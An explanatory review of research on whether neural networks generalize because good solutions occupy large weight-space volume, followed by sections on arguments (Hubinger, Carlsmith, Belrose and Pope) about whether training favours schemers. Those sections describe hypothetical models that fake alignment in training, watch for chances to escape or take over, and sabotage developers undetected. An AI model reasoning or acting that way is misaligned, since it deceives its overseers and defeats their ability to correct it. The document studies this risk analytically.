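Random weights have probability zero of computing a given continuous function exactly, so its volume has to include some tolerance. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. For example, if the loss is w² for a single weight w, keeping it below 10⁻⁸ requires w to be within 10⁻⁴ of its best value, 0. If the loss is w⁴, w only has to be within 10⁻², a range 100 times as wide. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁶, these distances become 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, so the ratio grows to 10,000. The volume with loss within c of the minimum generally shrinks like c^λ, possibly with logarithmic factors, where λ is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that λ is N/2 for a solution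 with N weights if the loss curves in every direction. Solutions with a smaller λ take up a growing share of the volume as the tolerance tightens. Ordinary curvature can miss differences in λ, since w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at 0, but λ is ¼ for w⁴ and ⅙ for w⁶.

### From volume to accurate predictions

The most direct way to learn by volume is Guess and Check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data. It returns each function f that fits with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce f and P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule with P(f) as the prior, so Guess and Check samples from a Bayesian posterior.

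There is a guarantee for such a sampler. For a task with two classes and m training examples that some function of the network fits, its expected error ε on new examples satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The higher P(S), the probability of fitting the training data by luck, the lower the bound on the error. With 1,000 examples and δ at 0.05, a P(S) of 10⁻⁴³ gives a bound of 10.4%. For labels produced by coin flips, P(S) is typically around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is 51%, which is no better than chance.

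This strongly supports the volume hypothesis for Guess and Check. To apply the guarantee to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the region of zero training error nearly uniformly.

In the linear running example, gradient descent matches the random sampler. The sampler draws both weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps only the pairs that send the input (2, 1) almost exactly to 1. The kept weights are (0.4, 0.2) plus a random amount along (1, −2). Their predictions on the new input (0, 1) average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.89. Gradient descent started from a random draw from the same normal distribution leaves the starting weights' component along (1, −2) unchanged, so its predictions have the same distribution as the sampler's.

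The match depends on the starting weights. If gradient descent starts from weights a hundred times smaller than those the sampler draws, its predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.009. Gradient descent then selects the minimum-norm solution almost exactly, while the sampler mostly returns solutions far from it.

### SGD compared with a Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the same comparison for real networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once the network fitted all the training images. They recorded how each trained network labeled 100 test images, and counted two networks as computing the same function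 if they gave all 100 images the same labels, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions.

Guess and Check can't find a fit to 10,000 images in any feasible time, so the Bayesian results came from a million samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process gives the distribution of functions for a randomly weighted network in the limit of infinite width.

The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of labelings made up 90% of the probability under both. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average labeling has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian sampler. The methods also agreed for other optimizers, convolutional networks and a recurrent network that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the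 main source of inductive bias and that the optimizer makes a second-order difference.

The experiment is good evidence that which of the 10³⁰ labelings SGD reaches is related to their volume. It is weaker evidence about how much the optimizer contributes. The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and wide networks tend to train much like linear models, where the example above leads us to expect the two methods to agree. With so much training data, both methods also average fewer than two mistakes on 100 test images, which leaves little room for a difference. On a much smaller data set, with 301 radar measurements of the ionosphere for training, the optimizer Adam did somewhat better than the sampler, with an error of 4.59% against 5.41%.

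### Guess and Check on small image sets

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis in 2022 and tested it with actual random draws. They rescaled the networks' weights to make the losses comparable, and found that Guess and Check networks predicted about as well as SGD networks with similar losses. They concluded that SGD's implicit bias plays only a secondary role.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives the network very large scores from the start. Once the network fits the data, these large scores make the gradient of the log loss tiny, so SGD practically stops long before it can widen the margin.

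Peleg and Hein used each method to produce 2,000 versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights used by Chiang and colleagues, mean test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess and Check. With the standard, smaller starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network changes the size of the scores but not the predicted classes.

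A two-weight classifier shows how a gap like this can arise. If the input (2, 1) is labeled +1 and the weights are drawn in a random direction, 65% of the draws that classify this input correctly also assign +1 to the new input (0, 1). Gradient descent from zero assigns +1 every time, because it moves the weights straight along the widest-margin direction. If +1 is correct, random sampling does better than chance, and gradient descent raises the accuracy from 65% to 100%. Peleg and Hein likewise found that networks trained by SGD had wider estimated margins than those found by Guess and Check.

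They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. In this setting, then, the functions that predict best occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the training data.

Making the network wider improved SGD's accuracy but mostly didn't change the accuracy of Guess and Check or the probability that random weights fit the data. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of Guess and Check, and either lowered SGD's accuracy or left it about the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of width to the optimizer and the effect of depth to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth does harm when data are plentiful.

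SGD wasn't finding the best available solutions either. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network predicted much better when trained on 400 images than on a few dozen. The weights learned from 400 images would also have fitted a small training set, but SGD doesn't find them when it has only the small set.

All these results come from tasks with two classes and at most 32 training examples. The method can't handle much larger tasks. Guessing labels uniformly at random would take about 4 billion tries to fit 32 examples in two classes, and about 10⁶⁰⁰ to fit 600 examples in ten classes.

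### A model where width hurts and depth helps

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) settles the question by proof for one family of models. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The model is a product of weight matrices, in some cases with an activation function between them. Guess and Check redraws all the weights at random until a draw gives a training loss below a fixed threshold.

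Their first theorem covers models with a linear, tanh or other antisymmetric activation. As the width k grows, the probability that Guess and Check generalizes well approaches the probability that a single random draw, made without using the training data, does. For normally distributed weights, the two probabilities differ by at most a constant times 1/√k.

A 2-by-2 matrix shows why. Suppose we know that the first row is (1, 2) and that the second row starts with 3. If the matrix has rank 1, the missing entry must be 6. If the four entries are independent random numbers, the three known ones carry no information about the fourth. In a two-layer linear product, each entry is a sum of k random terms, and as k grows the entries approach independence, so fitting the known entries becomes useless for predicting the missing one.

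Gradient descent does much better with two linear layers, the case where a comparable theorem exists. That earlier theorem guarantees that, with small random starting weights and suitable measurements, gradient descent approximately recovers the matrix with a probability that tends to 1 as the width grows. This fits gradient descent's tendency to find low-rank solutions when it starts from small weights. Alexander and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Guess and Check can be worse than gradient descent.

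Their second theorem shows that depth, by contrast, helps Guess and Check generalize. With linear layers, a true matrix of rank 1 and random weights rescaled so that the whole product has norm 1, the probability that Guess and Check fails to generalize is at most a constant divided by the number of layers. Multiplying random matrices makes one singular value dominate the others. For 2-by-2 matrices with independent normal entries, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller doubles, on average in the long run, with each further matrix. After ten matrices the ratio is around 1,000, so the product is nearly rank 1 and random draws favour the low-rank structure of the true matrix.

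The proof also needs measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, which rules out reading just three out of four entries. In simulations with 5-by-5 matrices of rank 1 and 15 measurements, Guess and Check did worse as the networks got wider and better as they got deeper. Gradient descent recovered the matrix well at all widths and depths tested with linear and tanh activations, and somewhat less well with leaky ReLU.

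So even for products of matrices, it isn't generally true that gradient descent is necessary or that any method will do. However, the first theorem fixes the training loss threshold before the width grows, so it doesn't rule out that Guess and Check would succeed with a strict enough threshold at each width. It also doesn't cover ordinary ReLU units, because they aren't antisymmetric.

### Measuring volume without guessing

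Larger training sets require a way to measure volumes without waiting for lucky draws. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics, does this with a biased random walk. The program divides the possible networks into bins, for instance by training and test accuracy, and keeps a running estimate g of the volume of each bin. It proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts it with probability

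min(1, g(current bin) / g(proposed bin)).

At each step, the walk also multiplies the estimate g for its current bin by a factor above 1. The walk therefore moves away from bins it has visited often and into rare ones, such as the bin of networks that fit every training example. Once it has visited all the bins about equally often, the program reduces the factor and continues. The final values of g are proportional to the true volumes.

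*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used this method on a small network that separates two spirals of points. Among networks with zero training error, those in the region of largest volume had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the measurements to networks with up to a million weights. At each level of training loss, they compared the typical network, meaning the kind that fills the most volume, with networks that SGD had trained to the same loss. The four tasks used data on spirals (40 training points), house prices (730), handwritten digits (250), and the electronic properties of polymers, predicted from text descriptions (about 450). In all four, the typical networks predicted at least as well as the SGD-trained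 ones. A deeper network trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs gave a similar result.

This is nearly the reverse of what Peleg and Hein found, but the advantage of the typical networks shrank as they got wider. On a further spiral task, where Yang and colleagues used Adam because SGD did much worse, the advantage was gone at a width of 1,000.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* also studied typical networks, but in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it starts to predict well. The typical networks had an even larger advantage in this setting. An optimizer based on the same sampling method removed the delay and found solutions that generalized despite large weights, so a small norm isn't necessary for good predictions, at least in this setting.

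### The gap narrows with more data

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They measured volumes for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes. The base network had about 76,000 weights, and the other two were deeper or wider. Near zero training error, the volume peaks at one test accuracy and falls so steeply on either side that a randomly chosen network that fits the training data would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that peak.

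They then trained the same networks with a version of Adam adapted to binary weights, using either the full training set or a small batch at each step. These are the test accuracies for the base network on MNIST:

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Gap in points | Small-batch training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 55.9% | 27.4 |
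| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 81.7% | 6.7 |

The gaps were also smaller with 600 images than with 30 for the other two networks and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, though they did not always shrink steadily. For the deeper network on MNIST with full-batch training, the gap fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6.

How far this supports the volume hypothesis depends on how we measure the gap between random sampling and gradient training. With 30 training images from MNIST, random sampling of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. Measured by this ratio, the advantage of gradient training also grew for the other two networks on MNIST, but it shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. With small batches, the ratio for the base network on MNIST fell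 from 1.6 to 1.4. These results therefore don't establish that the two methods would perform equally well with enough data.

The amount of data can't fully explain the earlier disagreement either. Yang and colleagues' spiral task had only 40 training points, slightly more than Peleg and Hein's maximum of 32 images. But one of the networks Yang and colleagues used on it had three layers of six units, making it much smaller than LeNet.

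Width probably accounts for part of the difference. Gradient training improved relative to random sampling as networks got wider in experiments by Peleg and Hein and by Yang and colleagues, and in the theorem on matrix products. The binary networks are a partial exception, since random sampling also improved with width, by two or three points on MNIST. The effect of depth varied more. Greater depth hurt random sampling on small image sets, helped it with spirals and rank-1 matrices, and had mixed effects in binary networks.

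Together, the experiments make it unlikely that either weight-space volume or gradient descent alone explains generalization. Random sampling, which doesn't use gradient descent, reached 75% accuracy with 600 images on a task where guessing gets 10%. But with the same architecture, SGD with standard starting weights made less than a quarter as many errors as Guess and Check on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. How much each factor contributes depends on the data and the network's width and depth, and nobody has measured this for a large language model.

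### The volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can still estimate the volume around one trained solution. Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights, move in many random directions, and record how far they can go before the network's behaviour changes by more than a set amount. They combine these distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution of the initial weights. This gives an estimate of the probability that randomly drawn initial weights would land in that region.

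For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated this probability at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, allowing an average KL divergence of 0.01 from the trained model's predictions. This improbability amounts to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits ordinarily used to store a weight at high precision. One possible reason for the excess is that the method tends to underestimate volumes, and they say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values. Another is that training can move weights to values that were very improbable at the start.

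Comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to fit the same training data but do badly on other images. The second network occupied a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. They still think real training probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. They prefer the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to its volume, though the optimizer may favour some points within the region over others.

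The volume of a single region can't confirm even that claim, because there may be many small regions of one kind and few large ones of another. If a thousand regions each have a volume of 1 and one region has a volume of 100, a random draw lands in one of the small regions ten times out of eleven.

More data can also change which regions are large. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and then measured the volume around each one using only a small subset of the images. All the networks fitted this subset, but those trained on more images predicted far better and occupied much smaller volumes than those trained on the subset alone. With little data, then, the largest regions don't contain the best predictors. As the training set grew, nearly all the volumes shrank, but the regions that had been largest shrank fastest,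 so the better predictors came to occupy relatively large regions. CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. In modular arithmetic and a spiral task, training sometimes found networks that occupied smaller volumes than networks trained on more data.

This agrees with the results for binary networks, where random sampling improved steadily with more images. It also means that the volume hypothesis can correctly describe what training finds without explaining why networks predict well. A network trained on 600 images may well end up in one of the largest regions and still predict much worse than a solution in a smaller region that fits the same images.

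### Equal accuracy with different mechanisms

Nearly all these tests compare predictions on held-out data, but networks with different internal mechanisms can make the same predictions. A random sampler might therefore match SGD in accuracy while usually finding a different mechanism.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports a case of this kind in modular arithmetic. Networks sampled from the region of largest volume and networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, both learned to generalize. The sampled networks had a higher effective rank in their attention and other layers, meaning that their weight matrices made substantial use of more directions. After both groups were trained to memorize new, noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original test, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

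## The argument that counting and simplicity favour hidden goals

Differences in mechanism matter most when one mechanism contains a hidden goal. A schemer is a model that performs well in training because doing so serves a different, longer-term goal. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argued that a schemer behaves in training exactly like a model with the goal its designers intended. Both models then fit the training data equally well, and inductive bias determines which one training produces. Hubinger's best guess was that this bias favours the schemer.

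"Training" here means everything up to the first moment when the model could do something catastrophic and feedback would come too late to correct it. Hubinger expected traps set before then to catch some early schemers, but not those capable enough to recognize a trap.

He also assumed that training is varied enough to remove ordinary mistakes. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead. Moving the coin around during training fixes this. With enough such corrections, only models that fully understand the designers' aim still perform well, but some of them could understand that aim without sharing it.

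In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a somewhat better-than-human model on varied, long real-world tasks. The estimate assumes that the model pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, including how its training works. His basic reason for concern is that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power later, a very wide range of goals would motivate a model to perform well, while the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific.

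### If the route through training matters

Path dependence is how much the final model depends on the route training took, not only on the data and architecture. According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, high path dependence would mean that small changes to training can greatly alter behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and interventions early in training can have large effects.

Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalized in completely different ways, and identical reinforcement learning set-ups sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. As evidence for low path dependence, networks that grok an arithmetic task all reach the same solution after a long period of poor predictions, and Mingard and colleagues found that SGD resembles a Bayesian sampler. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly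 towards low path dependence. But most of this evidence is about what networks predict rather than how they compute it, and the networks that He and colleagues trained on odd and even counts reached the same accuracy with different circuits.

Since the evidence was mixed, Hubinger made the argument separately for each extreme. He compared three classes of model, which he illustrated with three people who all follow the Bible: Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther wants to find out what the Bible says and do it, and Blaise Pascal wants to stay out of hell.

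| Class | Why it performs well in training | What training must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned (Jesus) | The intended goal is its own goal | The whole intended goal |
| Corrigibly aligned (Luther) | Its goal is to find out what the designers want and do it | A reliable pointer to what they want |
| Deceptively aligned (Pascal) | Good performance serves some other goal | Any long-term goal |

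With high path dependence, the outcome depends on how many changes each class requires and how much each change improves performance. Early in training, a model has proxies such as "go right", which are rough stand-ins for the intended goal. It also builds a world model, an internal representation of how things work, which eventually includes the training process.

A model becomes internally aligned only if its proxies are nearly perfect before it understands training. Hubinger considers this unlikely for a complex goal, because improving the proxies brings diminishing returns, while improving the world model keeps raising performance.

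The model will therefore probably understand the intended goal better than its proxies express it, and training can improve performance by closing this gap. In corrigible alignment, gradient descent replaces the proxies with a pointer to the relevant part of the world model. The pointer is hard to get right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but it will follow a human if it sees one first. Each failure lowers performance, so training needs many more corrections.

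To produce a deceptively aligned model, gradient descent only has to extend a proxy goal into the future, from gold coins now to gold coins forever. The model can already plan, so it then performs well in training in order to pursue coins later, immediately using everything it knows about what the designers want. From then on, the content of its goal doesn't affect its performance, so there is no gradient to correct it.

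Carlsmith questions several steps of this account. Gradient descent works by small changes, and extending a goal only partway towards the long term may bring no benefit. Before a model understands its situation, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers the reward. If the goal's content stops affecting performance, other pressures could make the goal drift, so a schemer might fail to protect the goal it was scheming for.

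### If only the finished algorithm matters

With low path dependence, every route ends at much the same solution, so only the properties of the finished algorithm count. Hubinger considers two, simplicity and speed. He measures simplicity by the algorithm's description length, which he splits into three parts:

complexity = world model + search procedure + objective.

All three classes need a good world model and a good procedure for finding plans, so he treats those parts as equal. The classes differ in what they have to store to specify an objective. An internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective, a corrigibly aligned model has to store a pointer good enough to identify it, and a schemer only has to store the simplest long-term objective it could have. As designers train for more complicated goals, the first two have to store more but the schemer doesn't, so beyond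 some point the schemer is simplest.

Hubinger argues that having to know what the designers want doesn't make a schemer more complex to describe, because it can work this out from its world model whenever it needs to. The result exists only in the network's temporary activity, so the weights don't have to store it a second time as a goal. Working it out does take extra computation.

Hubinger didn't claim to know how large the advantage for schemers is. If it is ten bits, a modest change to training might be enough to reverse the preference, but if it is 10,000 bits, developers might need a fundamentally different way of training.

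### Carlsmith's strict and hazy counting arguments

Hubinger also put the case as a count. There is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal, there are several ways to point to it, and there are a huge number of other long-term goals. Carlsmith states the argument without relying on simplicity, using the example of a model that training rewards for collecting gold coins within an episode, the stretch of time over which training scores it:

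1. A model that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It could value gold coins in the episode, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can value paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else over all time.
3. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore perform well.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

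He calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't endorse its last step. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but people still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. The strict argument allows for some selection by counting only models that already perform well. But it treats SGD as equally likely to select any of them, although schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which SGD selects.

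Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If those are the only two cuisines and Bob picks a restaurant at random, the probability that he ate Chinese food is 91%. If Bob picks a cuisine first and we don't know which he prefers, it is closer to 50%. The number of restaurants is still some evidence, for instance because a larger choice is more likely to include a very good one, but it no longer determines the probability by itself.

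Even if schemer goals vastly outnumber non-schemer goals, training might still select a non-schemer. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred such steps would cancel the ratio, and Carlsmith thinks a very large training run might have more than a million steps. But if both kinds of model behave identically and scheming carries no penalty, the reward gives gradient descent no difference to select on.

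Carlsmith is persuaded by the version he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways a model could become a schemer and still perform well, so without a strong reason to think training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals that could lead to scheming makes it more plausible than an arbitrary story, such as a model performing well because it wants its developers to get a pay rise. Carlsmith gives that story little weight because it depends on one peculiar goal.

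He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries that it may appeal to him partly because people around him take scheming seriously. In a 2024 comment on Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), he explained that the argument assumes we have no strong reason to think SGD favours non-schemer goals, and that evidence against this premise could quickly outweigh the count. The hazy argument therefore supports taking scheming seriously while we know little about inductive bias, but it doesn't give a particular probability.

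### A count over random programs

In another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger set out his own version of the argument, in which some models are more likely than others. It uses a standard construction from computer science, a universal computer that reads its program from an endless tape where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One tape in eight begins with 101. In general, a program that fixes the first n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and shorter programs are more probable because they leave more of the tape free.

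Suppose again that all models need the same number of bits for their world model and search procedure. Hubinger gives the remaining quantities only as symbols:

- a is the number of bits in the simplest aligned objective.
- l is the minimum number of bits that make an objective long-term.
- b is the number of further bits needed to specify one particular long-term objective.

As an illustration, let a = 25, l = 20 and b = 10.

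| Objective | Bits fixed | Share of tapes |
|---|---|---|
| The simplest aligned objective | 25 | 2⁻²⁵, about 1 in 34 million |
| One complete schemer objective | 30 | 2⁻³⁰, about 1 in a billion |
| All schemer objectives together | 20 | 2⁻²⁰, about 1 in a million |

The aligned program is simpler than any single schemer and 32 times as probable. But the last ten bits of the schemer's objective can take 1,024 values, each giving a different schemer, so together the schemers are 32 times as probable as the aligned program. If nothing else fits the training data, a random tape that fits it contains a schemer 97% of the time.

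The comparison depends on l and a, but not on b. If making an objective long-term takes 27 bits instead of 20, the aligned program is four times as probable as all the schemers together, however many goals they could have. Hubinger thought that in practice a is probably larger than l + b. A single schemer would then be simpler than the simplest aligned model, and the argument would work without counting the schemers.

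The result also requires every setting of the last ten bits to give a goal that motivates scheming. If only one in 1,024 does, the schemers' share falls to 2⁻³⁰ and the aligned program's share is 32 times as large. So l has to include everything that makes scheming worthwhile for the model, not just the long time horizon. Carlsmith notes that some accounts of why scheming would benefit a model require quite specific goals.

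In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the calculation also assumes only one objective performs well without scheming. Goals that closely track the reward might also perform well without scheming, even if they aren't exactly what the designers intended. In the illustration, 32 objectives of 25 bits each would together have as large a share of the tapes as all the schemers. Hubinger agreed that the calculation leaves out such objectives. He presented it as a check that the reasoning is valid, though its premises about real networks could still be wrong.

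### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

In the illustration, the simplest single program is aligned, even though schemers have most of the probability. Carlsmith therefore separates the simplicity argument from the counting argument. According to the simplicity argument, so many goals motivate scheming that training can select a very simple one, whereas a non-schemer must have one of a few goals, which may be complicated.

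"Simple" can mean several things. Hubinger uses the length of the algorithm when written as a program, a length that depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers the number of parameters (weights) the network uses to encode the algorithm, because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate. He warns against a third use, in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". In that sense, schemers as a group are simple whenever they are numerous, so the simplicity argument only repeats the counting argument.

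Training might favour simple goals because a goal that takes fewer parameters leaves more of them free for earning reward, which is the reason Carlsmith finds most convincing. He also mentions the evidence that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. But if SGD favours simple functions because patterns in the world are simple, that explanation applies less well to goals. A simple theory of the weather may be more likely to be true, but no fact about the world makes one goal the true one for a model to have.

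Carlsmith's estimates of the savings are small. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up to a million parameters on average, so leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most a millionth of the network. The actual saving would be even smaller, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to predict what its designers will reward.

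The comparison then depends on how many extra parameters the model needs to turn a concept it already has into a goal. The goal can be pictured as a pointer to an entry in a list of concepts. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, it can label each with a different 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. Suppose that a non-schemer's goal has a pointer of average length and that each bit takes one parameter. The simplest schemer goal then saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

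Yet a 50-bit advantage would be decisive in Hubinger's calculation, where each extra bit halves a program's probability, because it would make a program 2⁵⁰ times as probable. Carlsmith instead treats simplicity mainly as a way to save capacity, and doesn't assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity. The strength of the simplicity argument therefore depends less on the number of bits than on how much each bit affects which model real training selects, which neither analysis measures.

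Carlsmith also finds it implausible that a strong simplicity bias would give a model trained only to collect gold coins the goal "maximize hydrogen". This would happen if training selected the simplest long-term goal regardless of the path training took, and that goal happened to be maximizing hydrogen. One could reply that concepts that are important in training become simpler to use as goals, but the same should then apply to the intended goal and to reward, which are especially important in training.

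*You Are What You Eat* (2025) raises a related worry that applies even when solutions don't perform equally well. It argues that when developers try to align a powerful model with complex human values, many data distributions may lead to simplistic and dangerous solutions. The argument draws on singular learning theory, in which a Bayesian learner can prefer a simpler model that fits the data less well. With n training examples, the posterior weight of a solution is roughly e^(−nL) n^(−λ), where L is its average loss and λ is the measure of complexity that describes how its volume shrinks. If a simpler solution has a λ lower by 50, then with 1,000 examples it is preferred as long as its loss is less than about 0.35 higher. With a million examples, that limit falls to about 0.0007. If the two solutions fit equally well, however, more data strengthens the preference for the simpler one.

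### What scheming costs

Carlsmith lists three kinds of reasoning that a schemer has to do and other models can skip. The schemer has to work out that performing well in training serves its goal. It has to keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or take over, while its developers may be setting traps. If it also sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith compares the extra computation that scheming requires with the parameters that a simpler goal saves, counting only the steps a schemer needs to conclude that it should perform well. If a network can perform at most 10,000 computational steps in sequence for each input, and reaching that conclusion takes ten, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation available for earning reward. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, even on the generous assumption that honesty takes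 a million parameters to represent. Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters.

He acknowledges that the comparison is rough. A percentage of computation and a percentage of parameters needn't affect performance equally. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or store the conclusion instead of recomputing it each time. The reasoning might also need its own parameters, which would reduce the saving from a simpler goal.

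Hubinger agrees that speed counts against schemers but doubts that developers can rely on it. His evidence comes from language models of different sizes trained on a translation task. The smallest models that could fit the training data made the worst predictions on new data. He concludes that favouring the least computation leads to poor predictions, so developers who want capable models will move away from doing so. But a smaller network also has fewer parameters, so by Carlsmith's parameter measure the same result could count against favouring simplicity too.

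Carlsmith gives some weight to another possible disadvantage of scheming, though he calls the argument speculative. He imagines two equally able people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for a payment at the end. He would expect the first to be better at it, because that person's habits and tastes all concern bricks, while the second has to keep deriving his interest in bricks from his interest in the payment. If a model's goals are likewise a tangle of habits rather than a separate component, a schemer might perform worse for the same reason.

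These differences matter only if training is sensitive enough to be affected by them. Reducing computation by 0.1% could easily have less effect than how early developers stop training or how much room they give the model to write out its reasoning. If so, neither the simpler goal nor the extra reasoning determines which model training selects, and an estimate of how likely scheming is depends mainly on how likely it seemed before considering these differences.

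## The argument that such counting shows nothing, and the replies

Carlsmith writes that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of the counting argument. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published in February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that the count deserves no weight. Their main reason is that the same argument predicts that neural networks will fail on new data, and they usually don't.

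### A parallel argument about overfitting

A network overfits when it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope construct a counting argument for overfitting. To do well on new inputs, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. So among the networks that fit the data, more overfit than generalize, and other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

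Belrose and Pope use the example of adding two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, ways to assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these give the right answers to 992 training problems, but almost none of those get even half of the remaining problems right. Belrose and Pope's software rounded the share that do to zero, but a calculation with logarithms puts it at about 1 in 10^185,000,000.

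Yet networks trained on 992 problems, about one pair in 100,000, do generalize. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues trained a one-block transformer on these problems with Adam. They also used weight decay, which explicitly pulls the weights towards zero, so the result is evidence of an inductive bias but not necessarily an implicit one. Each step used the whole training set, so noise from small batches cannot explain the result. Performance improved much faster with each added problem once the training set passed about 415 problems.

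To show that these networks can represent functions that overfit, Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gets 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to SGD's path through weight space. Wider networks also usually do better than narrower ones, at least when the starting weights and step size are adjusted to the width, whereas counting functions would lead us to expect the opposite, because wider networks can represent more functions.

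One commenter on the essay objected that overfitting is rare partly because researchers have spent years finding methods that avoid it, which they could do because a held-out test exposes overfitting. A schemer would pass the same test, so developers can't use it to detect scheming. This objection weakens the parallel between overfitting and scheming but doesn't remove it, because small networks with randomly drawn weights that happened to fit 600 images also predicted far better than chance, without any training method.

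### Counting programs instead of functions

In a comment on the essay, Hubinger agrees that networks generalize but denies that a proper count predicts they won't. He counts random programs, as in his calculation with random tapes, instead of counting each function once.

Suppose a program for the rule behind the training data takes 20 bits, and a program that memorizes the data takes 40 bits, plus another 30 to specify its outputs on new inputs.

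| Kind of program | Different functions | Bits each one fixes | Combined share of tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 1 | 20 | 2⁻²⁰, about 1 in a million |
| Memorizes the data | 2³⁰, about a billion | 70 | 2⁻⁴⁰, about 1 in a trillion |

Counting functions favors memorizing by a factor of a billion, but counting tapes favors the rule by a factor of a million, because the rule leaves more of the tape free.

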